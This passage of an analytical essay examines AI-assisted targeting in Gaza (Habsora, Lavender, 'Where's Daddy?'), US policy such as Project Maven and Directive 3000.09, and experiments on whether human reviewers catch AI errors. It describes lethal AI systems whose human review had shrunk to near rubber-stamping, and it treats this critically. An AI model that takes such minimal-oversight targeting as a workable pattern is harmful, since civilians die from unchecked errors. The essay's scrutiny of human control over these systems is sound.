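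A Patriot crew has almost no time to examine a target, whereas Israel's air force had trouble finding enough targets to strike.

Accounts of this shortage usually begin with the 2006 war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Egozi, covering the air campaign for FlightGlobal, described Israeli aircraft flying almost freely over Lebanon and striking from a pre-set "bank" of targets. A prepared list works well against fixed sites but badly against a single rocket tube that a crew can hide and move. Lambeth (2012), in *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered*, credits the air force with destroying most of Hezbollah's longer-range rockets on the first night. But Israel could not stop the daily short-range rocket fire at any point in the 34 days of fighting. The most important shortage was therefore probably of known launcher locations, not of buildings to bomb.

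Lambeth mainly blames Israel's strategy, arguing that the government's stated goals did not match the means it was willing to use. If he is right, a longer target list would not have made the campaign succeed.

According to a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in December 2024, another problem in 2006 was that intelligence units did not usually share what they knew with soldiers in the field. In response, the spy agency Mossad and Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, built a single database for all military intelligence, known as "the pool". Automated systems later used its data to generate targets.

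Unit 8200 also kept a target bank, which listed the coordinates of people and infrastructure belonging to Hamas and Hezbollah, down to the specific tunnel or apartment building floor. Under the original rules, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank, and analysts had to keep each entry up to date.

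The second source guards against misread evidence and the updates against outdated records. All of this takes skilled labour, which partly explains why the bank grew slowly.

### Sariel and the "human bottleneck"

Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer, wanted machines to take over much of this work. In 2019 he began a sabbatical year at the US National Defense University, during which he wrote *The Human-Machine Team*. He published the book under a pen name in 2021 and took command of Unit 8200 in February of that year.

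The book proposes target banks holding the names, locations and behaviour patterns of thousands of suspects. Sariel thought AI could replace 80 per cent of intelligence analysts specialising in foreign languages within five years. He argued that in wartime it could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" that slowed target creation.

His case is strong for finding targets but weaker for confirming them. Analysts cannot examine every field in Gaza across years of satellite images, and a machine that looks for signs of digging could find launchers they would miss. But confirming a target from two sources is slow because somebody has to find the second source and decide whether it supports the first, and this work grows as the software proposes more targets.

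Sariel's colleagues seem to have wanted to speed up both kinds of work. One former military official described the idea as training AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". A model trained that way would learn from earlier officers' decisions and tend to copy their mistakes as well as their skill.

### How Habsora makes a target

According to the NZ Herald, the military built Habsora, which means "the Gospel", on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms, each with a narrow task. These algorithms draw on intercepted messages, satellite images, drone and aircraft sensors, underground seismic monitors, and databases of phone numbers, contacts and chat groups.

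One image-recognition algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Lavender, which Unit 8200 developed in 2020, scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their address or phone number.

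The results feed into Habsora, which analysts can query. It might return the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or rocket. An analyst vets this nomination, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank if it passes. Agreement among Habsora's algorithms is weaker support for a nomination than it looks if several of them rely on the same phone records.

There is dispute over how much of the targeting officer's job Habsora does. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* suggests that software could point analysts to areas of interest while people create the actual target. It adds that forces have used computers to process targeting intelligence for decades. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises a similar account that the Israeli military gave in June 2024. In that account, Habsora directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, and the analysts must investigate independently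 and obtain an officer's approval. Both accounts leave the legal and military judgement to people, but neither establishes how much independent work an analyst did on a typical suggestion.

### What the Kochavi figures compare

The best-known numbers about Habsora come from Aviv Kochavi, Israel's chief of staff until January 2023. He said in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the 11-day war of May 2021 its new targeting directorate produced 100 a day, and the air force attacked half of them.

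Both figures are rates at which the directorate produced targets, not rates of strikes. At 100 a day for 11 days, it would have produced 1,100 targets, and forces would have attacked about 550 of them. A Unit 8200 commander gave a fairly close figure, saying that data science had helped the military hit 450 targets in that war. Kochavi did not explain what happened to the other half. Reviewers may have rejected some, and others may have gone into the target bank for later.

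Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase, but it compares an ordinary year with the busiest days of a war. Kochavi gave a much smaller figure in a speech reported in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’* (2022), saying that Israel now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena", a 6- to 12-fold increase. Both statements can be true, since the speech covered several fronts and did not refer specifically to wartime. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to routine output.

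Production had clearly risen before the next war. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, the directorate entered the war in October 2023 with several thousand identified targets in Gaza. At 50 a year, even 3,000 targets would have taken 60 years to identify.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Kochavi gave no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the hundred nominations a day were wrong. The directorate also had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so software alone did not produce its output.

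### Audits and dissent

The military tested parts of the system. One internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language tools misunderstood important slang, according to former senior officers who spoke to the Post. Another audit found that a language tool's prediction was less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell when a speaker meant the fruit.

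Senior commanders often could not allow for such a weakness because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying evidence, but one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew which kind of source was behind a finding. In the model's terms, this lowers *k*, the share of errors that review catches, because reviewers cannot tell which findings need the closest look.

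Senior officers disagreed about the growing use of AI. Kochavi recalled that a general had told him before the 2021 war that "artificial intelligence doesn't win wars". After the war, Kochavi asked him what he had to say now. But former commanders of Unit 8200 met to share their concern about a "religious attitude toward AI" under Sariel. The unit cut Arabic specialists, who were among the people best able to catch a language tool's mistakes, and removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

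Two former senior commanders, speaking anonymously, called the focus on AI a significant reason why the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 surprised Israel. They said that analysts had found it harder to raise warnings with senior leaders. Both were critics speaking in hindsight, and the failure had several possible causes. The military maintains that its tools make targeting more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

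The military faced much less pressure to correct errors in its target bank than Patriot's errors had created. When Patriot shot down a Tornado, it left wreckage, two dead airmen and an ally demanding an explanation. A mislabelled apartment in a target bank does the force no harm until somebody strikes it, and even then the force may never learn of the mistake. When the bank ran low in the war that followed, the military used Habsora to refill it.

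### Project Maven and the American directive

The United States began with a narrower problem when the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone footage than they could watch (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). The software searched the video for objects of interest and only later grew into a system for managing targets and strikes.

Google was Maven's original AI contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed an open letter against the work, and several engineers resigned. The company responded by letting the contract expire and publishing principles that ruled out work on weapons. The programme continued, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor. Google has since dropped its restriction on weapons work.

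The Pentagon had already set American policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, the kind Patriot's automatic mode is meant to counter, are exempt. The revision of January 2023, in force until the Pentagon changed the policy again in 2026, kept the phrase about human judgment and added the department's ethical principles for AI.

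The word "appropriate" allows a commander to give a missile defence more freedom than a weapon that targets people in a town, but it sets no minimum for human involvement. Hawley writes that an older rule required air defences to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the rule satisfied if there was a person at the console.

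Statements by American officers show how much room the policy left. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, telling senators in 2020 that some systems should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A year later, the Pentagon said its rules for countering small drones still required a human in the loop.

The directive is also limited to weapons, whereas Maven and Habsora are software that proposes targets to people. Their nominations could shape a strike without triggering the directive's senior review, as long as a person made the final selection. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, sees a regulatory gap in the use of AI for target development. He proposes a standard of "meaningful human control" that would cover developing and selecting targets as well as attacking them.

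## Gaza from October 2023: faster target generation and weaker checks

About two days into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Herzi Halevi, then head of Israel's military, told ministers that its aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they had not hit 5,000. Halevi replied that the military did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from a later account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

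By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the military put its total at 15,000 targets struck in Gaza. In 2014 it had struck fewer than half that number over 51 days of fighting. The 2023 total works out to about 430 a day, down from 750 a day in the first two days, when the air force could draw on its target bank. If Halevi's answer was accurate, the bank held fewer than 5,000 approved targets, so at least 10,000 came from elsewhere. That is roughly 300 new targets a day for a month, three times the rate Kochavi gave for the 2021 war. Some of these targets probably came from repeat strikes or requests from ground troops, so Habsora cannot account for all of them. But the military has called AI a "game changer" for producing targets faster, according to Fortune (2025).

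Habsora mostly proposed buildings as targets. Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham investigated its wartime use for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call in November 2023. He linked the destruction of the first weeks to the combination of a faster supply of targets, wider permission to bomb non-military sites, and looser limits on civilian deaths.

The military's stated goal for Habsora was a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's finding, according to RUSI. A match is good evidence of accuracy if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the recommendation, but an analyst who accepts every recommendation will also produce a complete match.

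### How Lavender scored people

The Lavender system proposed people as targets. Most of what outsiders know about its wartime use comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools.

Before the war, the military reserved the term "human target" for a few dozen senior operatives, whom its rules allowed it to kill at home even with civilians nearby. After 7 October, it extended the term to every member of Hamas's armed wing. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this was why the military turned to software.

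The scoring worked in four steps:

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The software learned which features those people had in common, such as patterns of communication.
3. It looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
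4. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.

Nobody outside the military has a full list of the features. The best-known examples, such as frequent changes of phone or address, come from Sariel's book, which does not mention Lavender by name. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises an analysis in which Human Rights Watch expressed a similar reservation and questioned the logic of such signals. People in a war zone lose phones, borrow them from relatives and move house to stay alive. A feature that separated militants from civilians in 2022 may therefore have stopped doing so by November 2023, when much of the population was on the move.

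A source who had worked with the data scientists said they had also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data, which he saw as a problem because he did not consider them militants. A model trained on police officers' phone habits will tend to flag other people with similar habits. The officers told Abraham that Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, as well as militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

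### From a threshold to 37,000 names

At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population. B. said that this figure "changed all the time" with the threshold, which means it was never a stable estimate of how many militants there were. B. also said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors were shouting for more.

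Lowering a threshold does more damage than the average error rate shows. Suppose 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Officers then lower the threshold and add 10,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are not militants. The error rate for the whole list rises to only about 13 per cent, but almost a third of the new strikes would be aimed at the wrong person.

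About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff tested Lavender by manually checking a random sample of several hundred names, and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. On that basis, Abraham's sources said, the military let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. An error rate of 10 per cent across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed.

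The sample of 300 names was large enough to put the true figure between about 87 and 93 per cent, allowing for chance. But the test applied only to the threshold in use that day, and its result would not hold for a lower one. The test also measured affiliation with Hamas, which one of the officers called a vague category, since it could include people who had left the group or who helped it without pay.

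A check of names also could not detect a phone that had changed hands. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the air force then bombed at home with his family. If that is right, the share of strikes aimed at the wrong person may well have been above 10 per cent.

### "Where's Daddy?"

Bombing a person on the target list also required knowing his location. The surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family home, and several tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of listed people at once. When a listed person entered his home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing.

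The officers told Abraham that the military preferred to attack junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there than in combat. This explains why so many strikes hit families. The officers distinguished these attacks from strikes on fighters operating from civilian buildings, and said that there was no military activity in many of the targeted homes.

The alert recorded a target's arrival at home, but the strike could come hours later. In one case, a target was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force struck at 3 a.m., after he had taken his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. Even if Lavender had identified the man correctly, the strike would still have been wrong, because nobody checked again that he was home before the strike. Three sources knew of a strike on a family home in which the intended target was absent.

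Control over the tracking list was loose. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative, which in retrospect seemed a serious decision for someone of his rank. An officer still had to act on the alerts from "Where's Daddy?", but adding names in bulk had become the most consequential human decision in the process.

### How the checks shrank

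Under the older procedure, killing one person required a lengthy process the military called incrimination. Officers cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, then found out where he lived and when he was at home.

The military first relaxed its requirement for corroboration. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, it had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one during the war and in some cases did without any.

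Officers then spent less time on each name. B. said that they checked the machine's output for errors at first, but once it seemed to be right most of the time, they only confirmed that the target was a man. Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a female voice on the phone indicated a mistake. Each check took B. about 20 seconds, and he did dozens a day. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

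Other approvals reportedly took between three minutes and five hours. The figures can all be true because the military did not treat every target alike. An officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that checking a target was worth an officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant, and that one had to accept the margin of error.

Listening for a male voice catches the error when a man's phone has passed to his wife or daughter, but not when it has passed to his son or brother, or when the software has mistaken a male civil defence worker for a fighter. The share of errors that review catches, *k*, was therefore close to zero for civilian men, although an officer was still formally in the loop.

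A lack of staff does not fully explain why officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day and about a week for 250. Israel's targeting directorate had hundreds of people before the war. They had other work, and full incrimination would surely have taken longer than half an hour a name. Still, the military could have checked names much more thoroughly than the officers described if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

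### Counting the people inside

After checking the target, officers had to estimate how many civilians would die with him. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had spent a lot of time establishing who was in a house. Abraham's sources said that software now estimated the number of occupants from records. It took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. Some results were not whole numbers.

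That method can give the right total for a neighbourhood but a badly wrong number for a single house. If half the residents leave a street of five houses that each held ten people, the software counts five people in each house. If the 25 who stayed have all gathered in the sturdiest house, the software still counts five people there and five in each of the four empty houses. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

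The military used a similar shortcut for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. According to Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site summarising the Post's report, analysts received a simple formula that divided the number of mobile phones connecting in a district by the number of people who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building could go to a commander for a decision.

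A count of phones misses young children and anyone whose battery is dead, and Gaza had little electricity for charging. A percentage is also a poor basis for a rule about deaths, because the commander would need the number of people inside to judge proportionality. At 25 per cent occupancy, a house for eight people holds two, while an apartment block for 200 holds 50.

### Permitted deaths and cheap bombs

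The estimate then had to fall within a limit. Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, the military did not authorise any civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. In the first weeks of the war, one source said, it allowed up to 20 for each junior target, while another put the figure at 15. B. recalled that the limit was nominally 15 in the first week, when officers barely counted civilians, then fell to five and later rose again. When the limit was five, he said, it became really difficult to attack, because officers could not approve a strike if a whole family was at home.

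The military approved far more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. B. said that the military expected to kill over 100 civilians in the strike on the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya battalion on 2 December 2023. Another source put the number at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State. Gersten said that the limit on civilian deaths was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. He said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

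The choice of weapon made the harm worse. Three sources said the military killed junior targets only with unguided bombs, which bring down a whole house. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," one said. A militant on an upper floor of a high-rise was safer than one in a small building, because killing him would have required a more precise and expensive bomb. CNN reported in December 2023 that, by US intelligence estimates, about 45 per cent of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided.

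This is good evidence of a low error cost. One of Abraham's sources called these men "garbage targets", and the refusal to use guided bombs on them also suggests that *V*, the value of a valid strike, was small. In the model's starting case, skipping a proper review makes sense only if the cost of a wrong strike is below 2.25 times *V*. A force that skips the review for targets it won't use guided bombs on is therefore treating the death of a wrongly identified man and his family as a very small loss to itself.

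The military also dropped a check that would have shown how often it was wrong. After earlier assassinations, intelligence staff had listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the target was dead and who had died with him. The sources said staff stopped doing this for junior targets to save time, and learned from the air force only whether the building had blown up. Without the information from the calls, nobody could update the 90 per cent figure from the first weeks, and no officer had to explain a particular mistake.

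The sources give accounts of how long this lasted that cannot both be right as they stand. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. But the approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and another source said that the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked only some weeks later, when ground troops were in Gaza. By April 2024 the practice had ended, partly because of American pressure and partly because so many homes had been destroyed that the software could no longer match people to addresses. Of these reasons, only the American pressure was a penalty for harming civilians.

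### Tzayad and the ground war

Much less is known about targeting for ground forces. Their central command system, which Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* describes, is called Tzayad, and the arms company Elbit Systems develops and maintains it. It maps Israeli units and suspected enemy positions. In July 2026 the Guardian reported on a presentation at a RUSI conference in London by Miki Edelstein, an Elbit executive and reserve major general. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata*, a Bosnian account of the Guardian's story, gives the main figures. They cover all of Israel's fronts from 7 October 2023 to the end of 2025:

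- 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets"
- more than 46,000 joint strikes based on real-time intelligence
- a fall in the time needed to deliver fire support, from 40–50 minutes to between one and seven minutes

If the first figure, 850,000, is a count of targets, it works out to about 1,040 a day. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told the Guardian that it is hard to assess even 50 targets a day properly. After the presentation, Elbit withdrew that reading and told the newspaper that 850,000 was a total of operational data and system activity, not of actual enemy targets or strikes.

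Elbit's correction is plausible. A command system might log the same vehicle every time a sensor detects it, and 850,000 is close to 40 per cent of Gaza's population, so the number is useless as a count of people or buildings that Israel considered attacking. The 46,000 strikes, about 56 a day, are a better measure of tempo, and the correction, as Forbes BiH reports it, does not change that figure.

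The fall in response time may matter more. Edelstein said that a "man in the loop" still made the final decision on every attack. When fire support took 40 minutes, that person could ask for another look at the target during the wait. When it takes one minute, any such request delays the strike. Speed is easier to justify when troops are under fire, because a faster response can save lives and *d*, the chance of losing the target during a review, is high. These reasons don't apply when the target is a man asleep at home.

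### Israel's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told Abraham in 2024 that its AI systems are "auxiliary tools", that an analyst must independently examine each identified target, and that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It denied having a kill list. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that a person's inclusion in it is not sufficient grounds for an attack.

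In October 2026 the IDF said that AI has "never independently selected targets to strike" and denied that any rule set automatic limits such as 20 civilians for a junior militant, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. The IDF also said that it had reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war, including some with unintended civilian deaths, and acknowledged mistakes.

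Some of these statements fit the officers' accounts quite well. If B. spent 20 seconds on a name and then approved it, AI did not independently select the target. Calling Lavender a database also leaves open how its users used it. *Israeli military rejects documentary’s claims of deliberate civilian targeting* (David Israel, 2026) reports another part of the military's reply, in which the military went beyond the word "database" and said that Lavender helps researchers identify and prioritise potential targets. The officers also said they worked from a ranked list of people.

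The two sides contradict each other about the independent examination and the fixed casualty limits. Both could be describing something real about the examination if written directives required it but officers under pressure did not carry it out. Their accounts of the limits are harder to reconcile. A figure that officers treated as standing permission might have been, on paper, only a threshold for referring a strike to a superior, but Abraham's sources said they needed no special permission below it.

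The military also told the Washington Post, in a statement that Slashdot quotes, that its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. This could be true of an individual strike, since software can show that a building is crowded when a hurried officer would have guessed it was empty. B. said that everyone in the operations room had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism for identification more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

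Total harm can rise even when the error rate per strike falls, if the number of targets grows enough. Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel set out the arithmetic in a study that Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) summarises. If a system cuts the error rate by 90 per cent but the number of targets grows 300-fold, the number of wrong identifications grows 30-fold. The 300-fold increase is hypothetical, but after a 90 per cent cut, any increase of more than tenfold results in more wrong identifications than before.

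### The film *NAZA*

More testimony came in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA* premiered at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their faces and voices because the soldiers feared retaliation. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors conclude that killing civilians was intentional policy.

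One interviewee put Lavender's error rate at 15 per cent and said it had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures are higher than those of 2024, but they may describe the same system, since one person can have two phones. Another interviewee described an on-screen map where staff could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. The system did not separate children from adults. When asked for the highest number he remembered, he said 500 had been approved.

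The military called that claim "completely false" and said it had never planned or approved a strike with an expected toll anywhere near 500, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*. It also questioned whether the interviewees had served at all. In its first reply, reported in The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, it argued that some of them spoke about national strategy, which junior soldiers would not know.

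The most detailed criticism of the film's method is The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. The 24 interviewees cover many subjects, from burning houses to diplomacy, so far fewer support any one claim about AI, and viewers often cannot tell which speaker is which. The film gives no date, place or second source for the 500 approval, or for a strike that reportedly killed an elderly woman and her family because of Lavender. The filmmakers did not ask the military for a response before release. Some subtitles are also stronger than the Hebrew. For example, the speaker who described the 500 approval said "like, 500", and the English subtitle left out the hesitation.

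These faults are serious, and the claim about 500 deaths should carry little weight until somebody supplies a date or a document. They affect the 2024 investigation less, because Abraham gave the number of sources for several of its main claims (four for the 37,000 names, three for the unguided bombs, two for the casualty limits), named particular strikes, and printed the military's answers.

### What anonymous testimony can establish

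An officer who reports spending 20 seconds on a check is a good witness to that check, but a much weaker one to how the whole military behaved or how many people died. The military objects that the intelligence staff in the film saw only the early stages, before planners, legal advisers and commanders became involved. That is a fair reason to doubt what they say about final approvals, but it does little to undermine their account of identification, which was their own job.

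Adding up the witnesses is also misleading, because the directors had already published some of the film's testimony in their reports for +972, Local Call and the Guardian. The six sources from 2024 and the 24 from 2026 may therefore overlap. The same journalist chose them all. People who regret what they did are more likely to talk, although a few of Abraham's sources defended the system, and one said proudly that it had "proven itself".

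The Washington Post's investigation is valuable because a different newsroom carried it out, and it also found weaker corroboration of targets and a higher tolerance for civilian deaths. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. That is consistent with a policy of bombing people at home, but also with heavy bombing of residential areas for other reasons.

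This evidence makes it likely that officers approved many junior targets after very little review in the first weeks of the war. It is much weaker evidence of how many strikes resulted from Lavender. The military's internal records could show the number, because the software presumably logged when each name appeared, when an officer approved it and when the bomb fell.

### Policy or software

Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start, and that AI gave them the means and the legal cover. He says the military treated the bombing as thousands of separate decisions, so it could justify each strike on its own while nobody examined the total. In his view, the killing could not have reached this scale without the software. Experts quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* put more emphasis on the people who set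 the rules. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that people decided how the military used the systems, and the technology writer Brian Merchant said that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted.

Ben Daniel's claim about scale is too strong when applied to the destruction as a whole. Air forces flattened cities long before they had computers, and Israel struck 1,500 targets in two days, before its officers had permission to adopt Lavender's lists. Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi that the bombing need not wait for targets.

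Software errors can't explain most of the civilian deaths either. Gaza's health ministry, whose figures the United Nations considers reliable, had counted at least 73,658 dead by September 2026, according to NDTV's *Israeli Army "Categorically Rejects" Alleged AI Use In Targeting Gazans*. Senior Israeli officers estimate that two or three civilians died for every militant, which implies around 50,000 civilian deaths from all causes.

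In a hypothetical set of ten strikes, each hits a house containing one man marked by Lavender and five members of his family. If Lavender misidentified one of the men, the strikes kill 51 civilians, counting the 50 relatives and the man himself. A perfect identification check would stop the mistaken strike and save six of them, but the other 45 would still die. A rule against bombing junior militants in their family homes would save all 51.

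The software mattered most for the campaign against junior militants. Israel did not know who they were, and analysts could not have drawn up tens of thousands of names in a few weeks by the old method. Without Lavender, the permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant would have applied to far fewer people. But when the military cut that limit to five, B. found that he could hardly attack, even though Lavender was still producing names.

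## Experiments from 2024 to 2026 on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval spent about 20 seconds on each name. His account is good evidence of a hurried review, but it can't be used to calculate *k*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, because nobody recorded which of the names he approved were wrong. Researchers can measure *k* in an experiment because they choose which advice is wrong.

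Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a machine's bad advice, while *algorithm aversion* leads them to reject its good advice even when they have evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the USS Vincennes to show that aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. In 1988 the ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from its Aegis combat system.

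### The aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The sample included 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

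After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

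However, the researchers counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

The experiment also gives only rough evidence on time pressure. People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they had less time and the aircraft was better hidden, so either change could have caused the difference.

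Horowitz and Kahn justified using members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. They tested that assumption in their next study.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025 the two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gave the same task to cadets. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. That comparison group came from all nine countries, not only the United States.

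The researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide. They counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
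| Switched to a wrong answer, out of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows describe the same kind of error, but the rate is roughly twice as high in the third row because it excludes cases where the AI's advice was correct and could not mislead anyone, which were about half the total. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the estimate of their error rate, 8.3 per cent, is uncertain, with a range of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. Even so, they were clearly less likely than the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice.

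These figures also allow a rough estimate of *k*. To catch an error, a participant had to identify the aircraft correctly and then keep that answer. If cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, 77 per cent started with the right answer and about 8 per cent gave it up, leaving a *k* of about 0.69. The same calculation for the public gives about 0.34. Both estimates are probably too high, because practice had no time limit.

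On this estimate, cadets missed 31 per cent of the AI's errors, about 23 percentage points through their own misidentifications and 8 through deferring to the AI. Warning reviewers about automation bias would do little to reduce the misidentifications. Reviewers also need to be good at the task and to have enough evidence to do it.

#### The figure for distrust

The paper reports that aversion was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. It measures aversion as a failure to switch after correct advice, and notes that this may sometimes reflect confidence in one's first answer. The measure probably has a bigger problem, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or 519, which is close to the paper's total of 516. If those rounds are included,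 a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse.

At the cadets' practice accuracy, that would account for roughly 200 of the 229 cases of "aversion". In the remaining 30 or so, a cadet had the wrong answer and rejected the AI's correction. By this estimate, cadets rejected about half of the AI's corrections and the public rejected about 80 per cent. The cadets may therefore have been better at using correct advice as well as at resisting wrong advice, although the paper found no difference.

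#### Training and experience with AI

Cadets knew more about AI than the public did. Fourteen per cent answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 people in the whole nine-country sample. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, whereas the public tended to agree.

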